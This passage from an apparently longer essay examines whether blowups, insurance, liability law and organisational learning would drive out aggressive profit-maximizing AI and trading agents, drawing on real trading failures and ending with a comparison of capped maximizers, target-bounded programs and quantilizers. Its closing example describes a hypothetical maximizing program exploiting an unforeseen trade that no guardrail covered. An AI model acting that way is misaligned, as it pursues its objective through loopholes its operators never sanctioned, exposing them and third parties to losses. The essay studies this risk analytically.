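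Suppose that each time a common failure wipes out the aggressive agents, newcomers immediately bring the design back with one agent for every four bounded ones. The aggressive design then needs about 14 failure-free years to catch up, and in the long run it outnumbers the bounded design half the time. If newcomers bring back only one agent for every hundred bounded ones, the aggressive design is still in the majority 10% of the time. Its share keeps fluctuating and never settles at zero. These figures assume that the new agents have the same flaw. If operators fix it, the failure rate falls and the aggressive design does even better.

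Copying can also spread the design faster than profits do. Blume and Easley left copying out of their models, partly to isolate the effect of wealth moving between traders. They expect that effect to matter most in developed financial markets, where trades happen much faster than people learn from each other, and copying to matter more in small, slow markets such as housing in a single town. A company choosing an AI agent is perhaps closer to a house buyer than to a stock trader, because it makes the choice rarely and asks others what they use. Most of what they tell it will come from years without a blowup.

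The other obstacle is that the blowup may come too late. In the illustration, the aggressive design needs 23 years to outnumber bounded agents ten to one. Its chance of getting there without a common failure is 32% if such failures occur at a rate of 5% a year, and 79% if the rate is 1%. Faster growth also raises this chance. If the difference in growth were 50 points a year instead of 10, the aggressive design would reach ten to one in under five years, with a 79% chance of no failure even at the 5% rate.

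By then, customers may have built their systems around the aggressive agents, and suppliers of bounded ones may have closed for lack of sales. A failure shared by the aggressive agents would then hit ten out of every eleven agents and do far more damage than in the early years, but business could no longer shift to the bounded design if nobody still offered it.

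## Whether a blowup removes the firm that caused it

The growth calculations above are based on the assumption that a bad enough failure takes an aggressive agent out of the market. The argument's third premise is a similar claim about the agent's operator, that the losses fall on whoever chose the agent and remove or deter them. The table shows whether this held in five automated failures other than Knight's.

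| Failure | Cause | Loss | What happened to the operator | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HanMag Securities, Korea, December 2013 | A mistyped setting made its options software trade at absurd prices | 46.2 billion won, 2.3 times its equity | Went bankrupt | Mostly the other members of the exchange's clearing fund |
| Everbright Securities, China, August 2013 | A faulty arbitrage program sent 23.4 billion yuan of unintended buy orders | About 194 million yuan on paper, a quarter of its profit for half a year, plus 523 million yuan in penalties | Still in business | Its shareholders, and investors who bought during the price jump |
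| Infinium Capital Management, US, February 2010 | A program set up backwards bought oil futures | About $1 million, plus a $350,000 fine | Still trading when fined in 2011 | The firm |
| Zillow Offers, US, 2021 | Zillow paid more for houses than it could resell them for | $544–569 million, 17–18% of the company's cash and investments | Closed the program and kept its other businesses | Its shareholders, and the quarter of its staff who lost their jobs |
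| Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund, US, August 2007 | Many funds with similar holdings sold at once | More than 30% of the fund's value in a week | Received $3 billion of new money | The fund's existing investors |

Only HanMag went bankrupt. The others paid for their failures, sometimes heavily, and carried on.

### Malfunctions and strategies that failed

HanMag, a small futures broker, bought a licence for automated trading software in March 2013. The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* explains how it failed. Staff entered variables such as interest rates before the market opened, and the software then traded on them. On 12 December, an employee entered the days remaining divided by 0 instead of by 365. The software had no limits on the prices it would pay or accept. It offered to pay 62.65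 points for an option that others were selling at 34.55, and to sell the same option for 0.51 when buyers were offering 32.5. Song's (2014) *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* reports that HanMag had 20 billion won of equity and lost 46.2 billion in 143 seconds.

The Chinese securities regulator blamed the Everbright glitch on "program call errors and quota control failure", as quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. The program completed 7.27 billion yuan of its 23.4 billion yuan of orders. The Shanghai index rose nearly 6% within about two minutes.

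Infinium's program first traded with real money the day after its programmers finished it, following an hour or two of tests on past data instead of the usual six to eight weeks. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011), the program sent 6,767 one-contract oil orders in about three seconds, and within half a minute it had bought 4,612 contracts, worth roughly $355 million. Two automatic limits should have stopped it. The limit on order size never tripped because every order was for a single contract. The limit on the total number of contracts failed because staff had configured the program to trade oil against an energy fund instead of the fund against oil, and had set the limit for the fund.

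At each of these firms, a limit was missing or didn't work, but nothing suggests that a program pushed too hard for profit. HanMag's bankruptcy is weak evidence that blowups remove maximizers, because a modest program with the same mistyped setting would have traded just as badly.

Zillow Offers and the 2007 funds are more relevant, because their systems appear to have worked as designed. Zillow, an American property website, used its home value algorithm to buy houses quickly, repair them and resell them. In November 2021 it announced it would close the program. By then it owned 9,800 houses it was trying to sell and had contracts to buy another 8,200, according to Fortune (2021), and it expected to lose 5% to 7% on the whole portfolio. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

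The 2007 funds picked shares by statistical rules, betting on some and against others. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, tested the theory that many funds held similar portfolios and sold them at the same time. They simulated the returns of such portfolios and found evidence that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year, with the worst losses in the week of 6 August. Goldman Sachs (2007) also pointed to "an increase in overlapping trades". If one fund sells to raise cash, the shares it sells fall in price, and other funds that own them lose money and may have to sell too. This is a shared failure, although the funds had a strategy in common rather than code.

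Zillow comes closest to what the third premise describes. The company that chose the system bore the loss and gave up its home-buying business, although it still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. In a letter to shareholders, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow said the program would need too much equity capital at the scale required for steady profits, and would earn far less on it than expected. The loss deterred Zillow mainly by changing its estimate of future profits.

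Like the Knight case, this list doesn't include the number of comparable systems that never failed. The Korean Financial Services Commission's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (January 2014) puts algorithmic trading at about 40% of all trading in options on the country's main share index, but doesn't give the number of programs involved. HanMag's failure would suggest a serious risk if there were 20 programs, but a small one if there were 2,000.

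The list may also understate how often blowups close firms. A small private firm that loses everything can shut without public notice, whereas Infinium's million-dollar loss is on record because an exchange fined the firm. So one closure in five is not an estimate of the usual rate.

### Refinancing

A firm that runs out of money can stay open if new investors think its future earnings justify putting in more. Suppose a trading business would be worth $100 million with enough cash to operate, and a blowup leaves it $60 million short. Investors can supply the $60 million in return for 60% of the shares. The old owners keep 40%, which is better than closing, and the agent goes on trading. If the gap is $120 million, filling it would cost more than the business is worth, so the firm closes.

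HanMag was in the second position, since it caused losses of more than $45 million and had a market value of about $20 million, according to *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error*, an article on Risk.net. Knight was in the first position. Its rescuers took most of the company, so the old shareholders bore most of the loss, but its trading systems stayed in use.

Goldman's fund shows that a rescue can even be profitable. ProgramBusiness' *Goldman Sachs Hedge Fund Includes C.V. Starr and Others* (2007) reports that the fund held about $3.6 billion after the bad week. Since it had lost 30%, it must have held about $5.1 billion before, so its investors had lost roughly $1.5 billion. Goldman then put in $2 billion of its own money and raised another $1 billion from outsiders. By the end of the quarter the strategy had gained 16%, and Euromoney puts Goldman's profit on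 its new money at $320 million in three weeks. The rescuers shared in the recovery without having suffered the loss because they bought in after the fall.

Goldman's better-known quantitative fund, Global Alpha, got no such help. According to Naked Capitalism (2007), it lost 22.5% in August, the same managers stayed in charge, and investors received only a letter promising improvement. Investors asked for $1.6 billion back. The fund shrank without closing, which is selection in the wider sense. Investors can discipline a fund this way more easily than they can an ordinary company, where a shareholder who wants to leave has to find a buyer and the company keeps its capital.

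Malfunctions are probably easier to refinance than failed strategies. If a firm repairs the fault, investors can expect the old profits to resume. A firm whose strategy has failed has to persuade them that the losses were bad luck, as Goldman did when it argued that fundamentals did not justify the low prices of its funds' holdings. An aggressive agent with a fixable bug would then be more likely to survive a blowup than one with a bad plan. In Dutta and Radner's model, owners eventually give up because each rescue costs more than the last, but none of these firms needed enough rescues to test that.

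### Losses that fall on others

Who pays for a runaway program depends first on whether the exchange cancels its trades. The Shanghai exchange upheld Everbright's. Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains that every order had complied with the trading rules and that cancelling the trades would have hurt investors who had sold at high prices. Trades also stood after large errors in Taiwan and Japan in 2005 and in India in 2012, so the firms at fault bore the losses. American exchanges, however, cancelled clearly erroneous trades after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and again in August 2013, after a Goldman Sachs system sent mispriced derivatives orders. Cancellation spares the firm that made the mistake, at the expense of those who traded with it in good faith.

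HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to hold back payment, but the next day the exchange paid the other traders from a fund that all its members pay into. Most of the firms that profited returned the money. A hedge fund that had made around 36 billion won refused, and in 2023 Korea's Supreme Court let it keep its gains. Under Korean law, a party that makes a grossly negligent mistake can cancel the deal only if the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The courts were not convinced that the hedge fund had done so, because it had placed many of its orders before the market opened and traded in the same way before and after the day of the mistake.

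The exchange won its claim against HanMag for 41.1 billion won but recovered only 3.4 billion, about 8%, according to Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds*. Creditors with another 2.4 billion won of claims, including unpaid wages, got nothing. The exchange itself had paid nothing in 2013, so most of the loss stayed with the other members of the fund, who had no say in how HanMag set up its software. (Bizhankook dates the bankruptcy to February 2015, while The Korea Times (2015) puts it in early 2014.)

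Korea then made another such bankruptcy less likely. Within months, the FSC announced that the exchange would gain the power to cancel trades that threatened settlement, and that firms would pay a punitive fee for their mistakes. By late 2015 the exchange planned to extend this relief from derivatives to shares. These rules protect the other members of the fund, but they weaken selection, because a firm that repeats HanMag's error may now pay a fee and stay open.

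Everbright's mistake also cost people outside the firm. Many investors bought shares when the index jumped, and it had lost almost all of the gain by early afternoon. Everbright knew the cause and made 87.2 million yuan by selling index futures short before it told the public, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The regulator treated this as insider trading. It imposed a penalty of 523 million yuan, 2.7 times the paper loss, and banned four managers from the industry for life, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013).

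So Everbright's largest cost came from what its staff did after the program failed. The bans punished individual managers, which a company fine may not do, and should frighten others in the same position. But the lesson was more about disclosure than about the design of trading programs. The firm had earned 810 million yuan in the first half of 2013, slightly more than the loss and the penalty together, and it raised $1.1 billion from a share sale in Hong Kong three years later (Koh and Tan, *Everbright Securities Raises $1.1 Billion in Hong Kong Offering*).

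Infinium was fined for its own errors, but not until 2011. Another CME Group *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) describes a malfunction in October 2009, three months before the oil loss. The fines for the oil error and two malfunctions in 2009 totalled $850,000, according to International Business Times' *High-frequency oil trader fined for runaway trades*. They came too late to deter the February 2010 oil error, and Infinium's earlier malfunctions had not prevented it either.

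### Limited liability

The owners of a limited company can lose what they invested in it, but creditors and victims can't normally claim the owners' other property. If the firm closes, its owners therefore lose less than the damage it has done, so they may choose an agent that loses money overall when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

Suppose an agent earns $2 million a year more than a bounded one but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so switching to this agent leaves everyone combined $3 million a year worse off on average. If the firm that runs it has $100 million of capital, the firm can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is then $1 million a year, and it gains $1 million a year on average by switching. Lenders, trading partners or strangers would bear the other $400 million, an expected loss of $4 million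 a year.

| Firm's capital | Its own expected loss a year | Its net gain from the aggressive agent | Expected loss to others a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | $4.8 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | nothing | $3 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | −$3 million | nothing |

The aggressive agent is attractive to any firm with less than $200 million in capital. The less capital a firm has, the more it gains from switching to the aggressive agent and the less it can pay after a blowup.

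A "judgment-proof" injurer is one that can't pay in full for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed that such an injurer has too little reason to reduce risk, because it treats any loss larger than its assets as if it equalled them. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover harm it wouldn't otherwise pay for.

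Bankruptcy doesn't solve this, because with a 1% yearly risk, half of the aggressive firms are still in business after 69 years. If a firm with $100 million of capital reinvests its extra $2 million a year, it grows two percentage points faster than a bounded rival, while failures remove only 1% of aggressive firms each year. By the test in the previous section, the aggressive design spreads even though every blowup destroys the firm responsible. At $200 million, the extra growth and the extra failure rate are both 1%, so the advantage disappears at the same point as in the table.

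The example leaves out some reasons for caution. If future profits make the firm, with its $100 million of capital, worth $250 million to its owners, a fatal blowup costs them $250 million and the bounded agent is the better choice. The owner in Dutta and Radner's model is careful near bankruptcy for a similar reason. The incentive to gamble is therefore strongest in firms with little capital and modest prospects.

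Lenders and trading partners can also protect themselves. If lenders understood the risk and stood to lose the whole $400 million, they would want an extra $4 million a year in interest, and the firm would lose $3 million by choosing the aggressive agent. Strangers can't charge in advance for a risk they never agreed to take. HanMag's fellow members had agreed to share losses, but through a common fund, so they couldn't refuse to deal with HanMag or charge it more for a fault they didn't know about.

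### Insurance and liability for AI agents

Operators of AI agents face the same incentive when an agent can do more damage than they can pay for. A company with a few employees can give an agent access to customers' accounts or other firms' systems, and the possible harm has little to do with the company's size. Insurance and liability law could each make the operator bear more of the cost of that harm.

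Insurance discourages aggressive agents only if the premium depends on which agent the firm uses. Suppose an ordinary business policy covers the whole $500 million loss and the insurer charges every customer the same premium. The firm then keeps the $2 million gain from the aggressive agent and bears none of the risk. Firms with enough capital to pay for their own blowups would also choose the aggressive agent.

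Insurers have started to withdraw from covering harm caused by AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that time.

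Insurance exclusions make rich firms more careful but can leave the victims of poor ones worse off. A firm with $500 million in capital that loses its cover bears the full expected loss of $5 million a year, so it should switch to the bounded agent. A firm with $100 million still gains $1 million a year from the aggressive agent, and its victims no longer have an insurer to claim from.

Some insurers have moved the other way and sell policies made for AI. In April 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, tests agents against its own safety standard and offers to insure those that pass. An insurer that tests agents this way can charge more for dangerous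 ones instead of charging every customer the same premium.

In the example, the operator no longer gains by choosing the aggressive agent once it has to cover $200 million of the possible loss. A firm with $100 million of capital would therefore need only another $100 million of insurance, at a fair premium of $1 million a year, to lose its reason for choosing that agent. The law would have to require this insurance, because such a firm would not buy it voluntarily. Even then, victims would be $300 million short after a blowup.

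However, correctly priced insurance need not favour a bounded design. If a guardrail that costs almost nothing reduces the yearly chance of the loss from 1% to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $1 million a year. The aggressive agent with the guardrail is then worth $1 million a year more than the bounded one, even counting all losses. An insurer would charge less for the lower risk under either design and has no reason to ask about the agent's aim.

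Insurers also have to be able to pay. In the Financial Times article, an executive at the insurance broker Aon argued that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake. Insurance works only if most customers' losses are unrelated, which they would not be if the same mistake caused them.

Liability law determines what an operator or developer owes. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

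The European Union's new product liability directive (2024/2853) goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it is due to apply to products placed on the market after that date. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would drop a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI.

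The directive would not have covered most of the losses in this section. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A trading partner that loses money because of a runaway program, or a company whose database an agent deletes, has to rely on its contract or ordinary negligence law.

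Neither law requires operators to hold capital or insurance. Both can increase what a firm owes, but a firm with $100 million that owes $500 million still pays at most $100 million. They will therefore influence large developers and deployers, which have assets to pay with and a business to protect, more than a thinly funded company that runs someone else's agent. California's rule covers developers as well as users, so a victim may be able to sue the larger company behind the agent, but only if that company was legally at fault.

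## What firms change after a loss: the guardrails or the aim

A firm that has paid for its own blowup and survived has to decide what to change. The argument's fourth premise is that the firm replaces the agent's aim rather than just adding a guardrail. Organizations that run planes or rockets face a similar choice. An airline that wants its planes to leave on time could respond to a crash by requiring a de-icing check, which is a guardrail, or by no longer judging its staff on punctuality, which changes the aim.

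Researchers who studied organizations after failed launches, plane crashes and dangerous drugs mostly measured whether failures became rarer. They seldom recorded what the organizations changed, so their evidence on the fourth premise is indirect.

### Rockets and airliners

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared what rocket-launching organizations learned from their failures and from their successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, with 426 failures. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while success taught them little. A year later, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success. If that rate stays constant, half of what they learned from a failure is gone after six years.

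University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) illustrates its finding with two space shuttle flights. When a piece of insulation broke off Atlantis during launch, the mission succeeded and NASA hardly investigated. When the same thing happened to Columbia, the shuttle broke up and its crew of seven died. Investigators then recommended 29 changes to NASA's operations, communications and management, all meant to make shuttle flights safer. The aim changed too, but that decision came from President George W. Bush, who announced in January 2004 that the shuttle would retire once the International Space Station was complete.

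*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) tracked accidents and less serious incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, which averaged about four per 100,000 departures. Ten more events in the previous three years were associated with a drop of about 0.4 per 100,000 departures. The variety of causes mattered more. Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes, by one standard deviation, had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. Once the researchers accounted for this variety, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

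Repeating one kind of error generally didn't make it rarer, except for accidents with a single cause. This fits the SEC's criticism of Knight for fixing only the fault that had caused its 2011 loss.

An executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace the covers on the engine drives, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying, because its culture treated on-time departure as a key goal. A de-icing check and a checklist for engine covers would have left that pressure in place. So a firm can trace an accident to its aim, but this airline did so only after two different accidents close together, and the executive's account doesn't cover whether it then gave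 punctuality less weight.

The largest airlines showed no benefit from the variety of their own accidents. They improved with the industry's total experience, which suggests that they learned from others or benefited from better technology. Operators of automated agents could likewise learn from blowups at other firms.

### Doubts about the method

Learning from failure may be less common than these studies suggest. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both among papers whose method tends to find learning where there is none. That method, the usual one, predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. The paper applied it to 1,000 random outcomes with a 1% failure rate. These contained no learning, but the method still found a significant effect of past failures. In repeated trials, it produced this false result far more often than chance should allow.

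Part of the reason is that the total number of failures stays the same between one failure and the next, while the total number of successes climbs, and every such stretch by definition ends with a failure. A statistical model therefore tends to link more successes to a higher risk of failure, and more failures to a lower risk.

The paper then examined more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. The usual method found strong learning in a subset of these data, but it found an effect about twice as large in random data built to resemble them. A more direct test found no learning. If a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at the same hospital was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die that soon, on a base of about 1.2%. That test covers only the next few operations, so it could miss a reform that took a year to carry out.

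These results don't refute the earlier studies, whose methods differ from the usual one in various ways. Haunschild and Sullivan counted events in a moving three-year window, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends. Their findings are therefore probably more reliable than those on rocket launches.

### Lessons that fade

After a serious error, a firm may act for a while as if its aim had changed. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes research by Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler on 146 pharmaceutical companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, the companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles about clinical trials. They pushed less hard for new products as well as checking existing ones more carefully.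 According to Polidoro, no company in the sample managed to focus strongly on safety and innovation at the same time.

The change didn't last. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* describes a cycle in which firms repeatedly learn and forget. An article by one of the three researchers, published in Fernando Fischmann's *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), adds that the extra caution spread to products unrelated to the error, and that both the caution and the drop in patenting later faded. Firms forget as staff leave, new executives arrive and a quiet period creates a false sense of security. A company that launched only drugs it had proved safe gradually starts to launch any drug that nobody has proved unsafe.

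The oil company BP went through this cycle in five years. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an American safety board pressed the company to focus more on safety. Courts ruling on the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers in 2010, found that BP had kept cutting costs despite the risks.

Fading affects both answers to the fourth premise, guardrails and bounded aims. A loss cap in software doesn't wear out, but somebody has to keep it connected as the system around it changes. Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to anything. A bounded aim is no more permanent, because the target program's $20,000 is a number in a file that a manager who needs better results can raise in a minute.

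### The hot stove effect

Another theory predicts the opposite, that one bad loss can put people off a risky option for good. It is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, but will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argued that people and organizations may look averse to risk because they repeat what has worked. People who overrate an option keep using it and discover their mistake, but those who underrate it stop using it and never do. They found the same bias against risky and new options in competitive selection, which also reproduces success.

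Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the bias remains even if a bad start only makes people try the option less often. Suppose an owner tries an agent k times. Its results vary normally around zero, with standard deviation σ. If the average is positive, the owner tries it h more times, and otherwise only l more times. The owner's average over all the trials then has an expected value of

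−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

If owners run two trials, then ten more after a good start or one more after a bad start, their expected overall average is −0.14σ, although the agent's true average is zero. About 59% of owners end up with a negative average. If the first two results average +1, ten more results averaging zero reduce the overall average to about 0.17. If the first two average −1, one more result of zero brings it only to −0.67, so bad first impressions last longer than good ones.

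Nobody in this example reasons badly. Denrell also proved that people who update their beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule, are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) adds that even a learner who experiments optimally gives up a risky option only immediately after a bad result. The safe option then provides no new information about the risky one, so the learner has no reason to switch back.

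Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009), 42 students each made 400 choices between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. The students chose the better, riskier button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Eight students had nearly given it up, choosing it less than 5% of the time, while five chose it more than 90% of the time.

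Executives may react as Oprea's subjects did, by keeping larger reserves than others would. Denrell cites Dittmar and Duchin (2016), who found in field data that companies whose chief executives had been through financial distress at another firm had less debt and more cash.

Blowups would eventually favour bounded designs through learning alone if operators who switched after a blowup never switched back. Suppose each operator of an aggressive design has a 5% chance of a blowup each year and switches to a bounded design afterwards. If the switch is permanent, 92% of operators will have switched after 50 years. If they return to the aggressive design after six years on average, the bounded share levels off at 23%, because operators spend an average of 20 years with the aggressive design for every six with the bounded one.

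Three things make the permanent switch unlikely for automated agents:

- Most operators never get burned. At a 1% yearly risk, 90% of them have seen no blowup after ten years, and they think the agent is better than it is. People who judge by small samples also tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, as Fujikawa notes.
- The hot stove effect depends on not seeing what the abandoned option would have paid. The owner of a trading program can run it on live prices without placing orders, and can watch rivals that still use a similar one.
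- An owner who gives up an aggressive agent doesn't have to replace it with a bounded one. Zillow stopped buying houses altogether, and other firms might hand the work back to people.

### Trading rules after 2012

Regulators responded to trading failures with guardrails, and the European Union's are the most detailed. Since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm have had to comply with MiFID II, a 2014 directive on financial markets, and Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which spells out the controls.

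| Control | What a firm must have |
|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Automatic blocks on orders outside a price range or above a maximum value or size, and a limit on messages sent to the exchange |
| Execution throttle | Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns the system back on |
| Kill function | The ability to cancel at once any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues |
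| Testing | Tests outside the live market before it uses a new or substantially changed algorithm, and stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months |
| Controlled launch | Limits set in advance on the products, orders, positions and venues of a new algorithm |
| Monitoring | Real-time alerts within five seconds of the event |

Some of these controls address Knight's failures almost one for one. The execution throttle is similar to the counter that Power Peg had lost, but it is a guardrail because it belongs to the firm's control system, not to the algorithm's own decision rule. It would probably have stopped Power Peg within seconds, as long as its count didn't depend on the misplaced counter.

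None of these rules limits what an algorithm may try to maximize. The directive comes closest by requiring market makers to quote prices for an agreed part of the trading day, even when withdrawing would be more profitable, but they can still pursue as much profit as they like while quoting. In 2020, the US derivatives regulator withdrew a proposal for detailed rules on automated futures trading and adopted three general principles on risk controls instead.

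Rules can't show what firms would have done without them. The cases in the previous sections are a little more informative. Knight's trading business continued under Getco and then Virtu, Goldman put new money into the same strategy, and Zillow left the market. None of these firms is known to have kept its system and given it a more modest target. But while regulatory penalties are public, trading firms keep their strategies secret, so outsiders probably wouldn't know if one had rewritten its system's objective.

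The Knight section left open how owners respond when a profit-seeking strategy loses heavily while working as designed. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management is an example from before these rules. It used mathematical models to find bonds whose prices should converge, and it borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. In 1998 it lost more than $4 billion, and a group of banks took it over. Its founder, John Meriwether, opened a new fund the following year with similar trades and less borrowing. That fund closed in 2009 after losing 44% in the financial crisis.

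Meriwether and his investors kept the aim and tightened a limit, as the guardrail answer predicts. But the tighter limit did not prevent a second blowup, which the argument for bounded designs predicts. Still, the second fund lasted about ten years, and one founder is a small sample. People made the decisions at both funds, using models as tools, so the case is evidence about owners and not about automated agents.

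Controls also fail in firms that have many of them. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that sold the shares in portions, and it sold $1.4 billion across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They faulted the lack of a hard block on the whole order and a pop-up warning that the trader could dismiss without reading it all. Like Knight's router, the algorithm was filling an order, so it had no maximizing aim to replace. The partial block, the gradual selling and the trader's cancellation together limited sales to 0.3% of the mistaken order, even though each was flawed or slow.

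### How often a guardrail can fail

In the $500 million example, if the firm can pay in full, the aggressive agent's 1% yearly risk of the loss means an expected loss of $5 million a year, which outweighs the extra $2 million it earns. If a guardrail capped the loss at $20 million, the expected loss would fall to $0.2 million a year, and the aggressive agent would be the better choice by $1.8 million a year.

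If the guardrail fails in a share φ of blowups, the expected yearly loss in millions of dollars is

0.01 × [500φ + 20(1 − φ)] = 0.2 + 4.8φ

This reaches $2 million when φ is 37.5%. A guardrail that fails in one blowup out of three is still good enough for this firm to prefer the aggressive agent. (The calculation assumes that the guardrail costs nothing and that the bounded agent never blows up. If the bounded agent had an expected loss of $0.5 million a year, the guardrail could fail in almost half of all blowups.)

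A firm will rarely know φ. At a 1% yearly risk, it sees one blowup a century on average, so it can't wait for enough blowups to measure how often the guardrail fails. Public cases are a poor guide because when a limit stops a bad order in the first second, there is usually no loss and no news story. A firm can learn more by sending deliberately bad orders through a test system, which is partly why the European rules require testing, but such tests only cover mistakes that somebody thought of.

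So owners are unlikely to learn from experience that their guardrails are too weak. One firm might run for generations without finding out that its guardrail fails in half of blowups. A thousand similar firms would together have about ten blowups a year, enough for a regulator or insurer to notice the pattern if it had data on all of them, including the ones the guardrails contained.

### When protection invites larger stakes

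People sometimes take more risks when they are better protected, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers drove more dangerously in cars with compulsory safety equipment, and that pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside the cars. Later work found much less of this. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav found that the laws reduced deaths overall, with no clear sign of more dangerous driving.

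Trading firms have a stronger reason than drivers to take more risk once they are protected, because they profit directly from larger stakes. If the firm with the guardrail doubles its positions, its extra profit rises only from $2 million to $3 million, because large trades move prices against it. A blowup would now cost $1 billion without the cap, but the cap still limits the loss to $20 million, and the chance of a blowup is still 1%.

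| Share of blowups in which the guardrail fails | Yearly gain over the bounded agent, original stakes | Yearly gain over the bounded agent, doubled stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.8 million | $2.8 million |
| 10% | $1.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 20% | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 37.5% | nothing | −$0.9 million |
| 100% | −$3 million | −$7 million |

A firm that believes its guardrail fails in less than 20% of blowups should double its stakes. Without a guardrail, doubling would have lost it $7 million a year. Doubling also makes the firm more dependent on the guardrail, because the aggressive agent then pays only if the guardrail fails in at most about 29% of blowups, down from 37.5%.

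At a failure rate of 10%, the doubled agent's expected loss is about $1.2 million a year, compared with $5 million for the original agent without a guardrail. So the guardrail makes the aggressive agent safer. But without a guardrail, a firm that had to pay its own losses would have used the bounded agent instead. If the guardrail leads that firm to switch to the doubled agent, the firm takes on a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion. If a thousand firms made the same choice, about one a year would lose that much.

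Whether firms compensate this much depends on who sets the stakes. If the same risk officer controls the cap and the position limits, the firm can hold both fixed. Compensation is more likely if traders receive bonuses on profit and regard the cap as someone else's responsibility.

### A guarded maximizer and a bounded design compared

A guarded maximizer, such as the capped program, can behave exactly like a bounded design where somebody foresaw a danger and set a limit. For example, if a firm bans positions above $1 million and the bounded program was designed never to exceed $1 million, no one could tell the two programs apart by the size of their positions.

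The two approaches differ where nobody set a limit. Suppose the capped program from the first section discovers that it can sell other traders insurance against a market crash. On almost every day, this earns $5,000 and comes nowhere near the daily loss cap of $200,000. When the crash arrives, prices jump so fast that the program owes $6 million before the cap takes effect. Nobody banned the trade because nobody had thought of it. The program will make it every day, on the largest scale it can, because it always improves the program's score.

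The target program has less reason to sell crash insurance. On a day when ordinary trades have already made $20,000, it sells none. When it is behind, though, selling insurance is an easy way to reach the target, so it may do so on days when things are already going badly.

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best tenth of what human traders would do, has a firmer limit. If human traders sell crash insurance on one day in 1,000, the quantilizer sells it on at most one day in 100, or about 2.5 days in a trading year, compared with 250 for the capped program.

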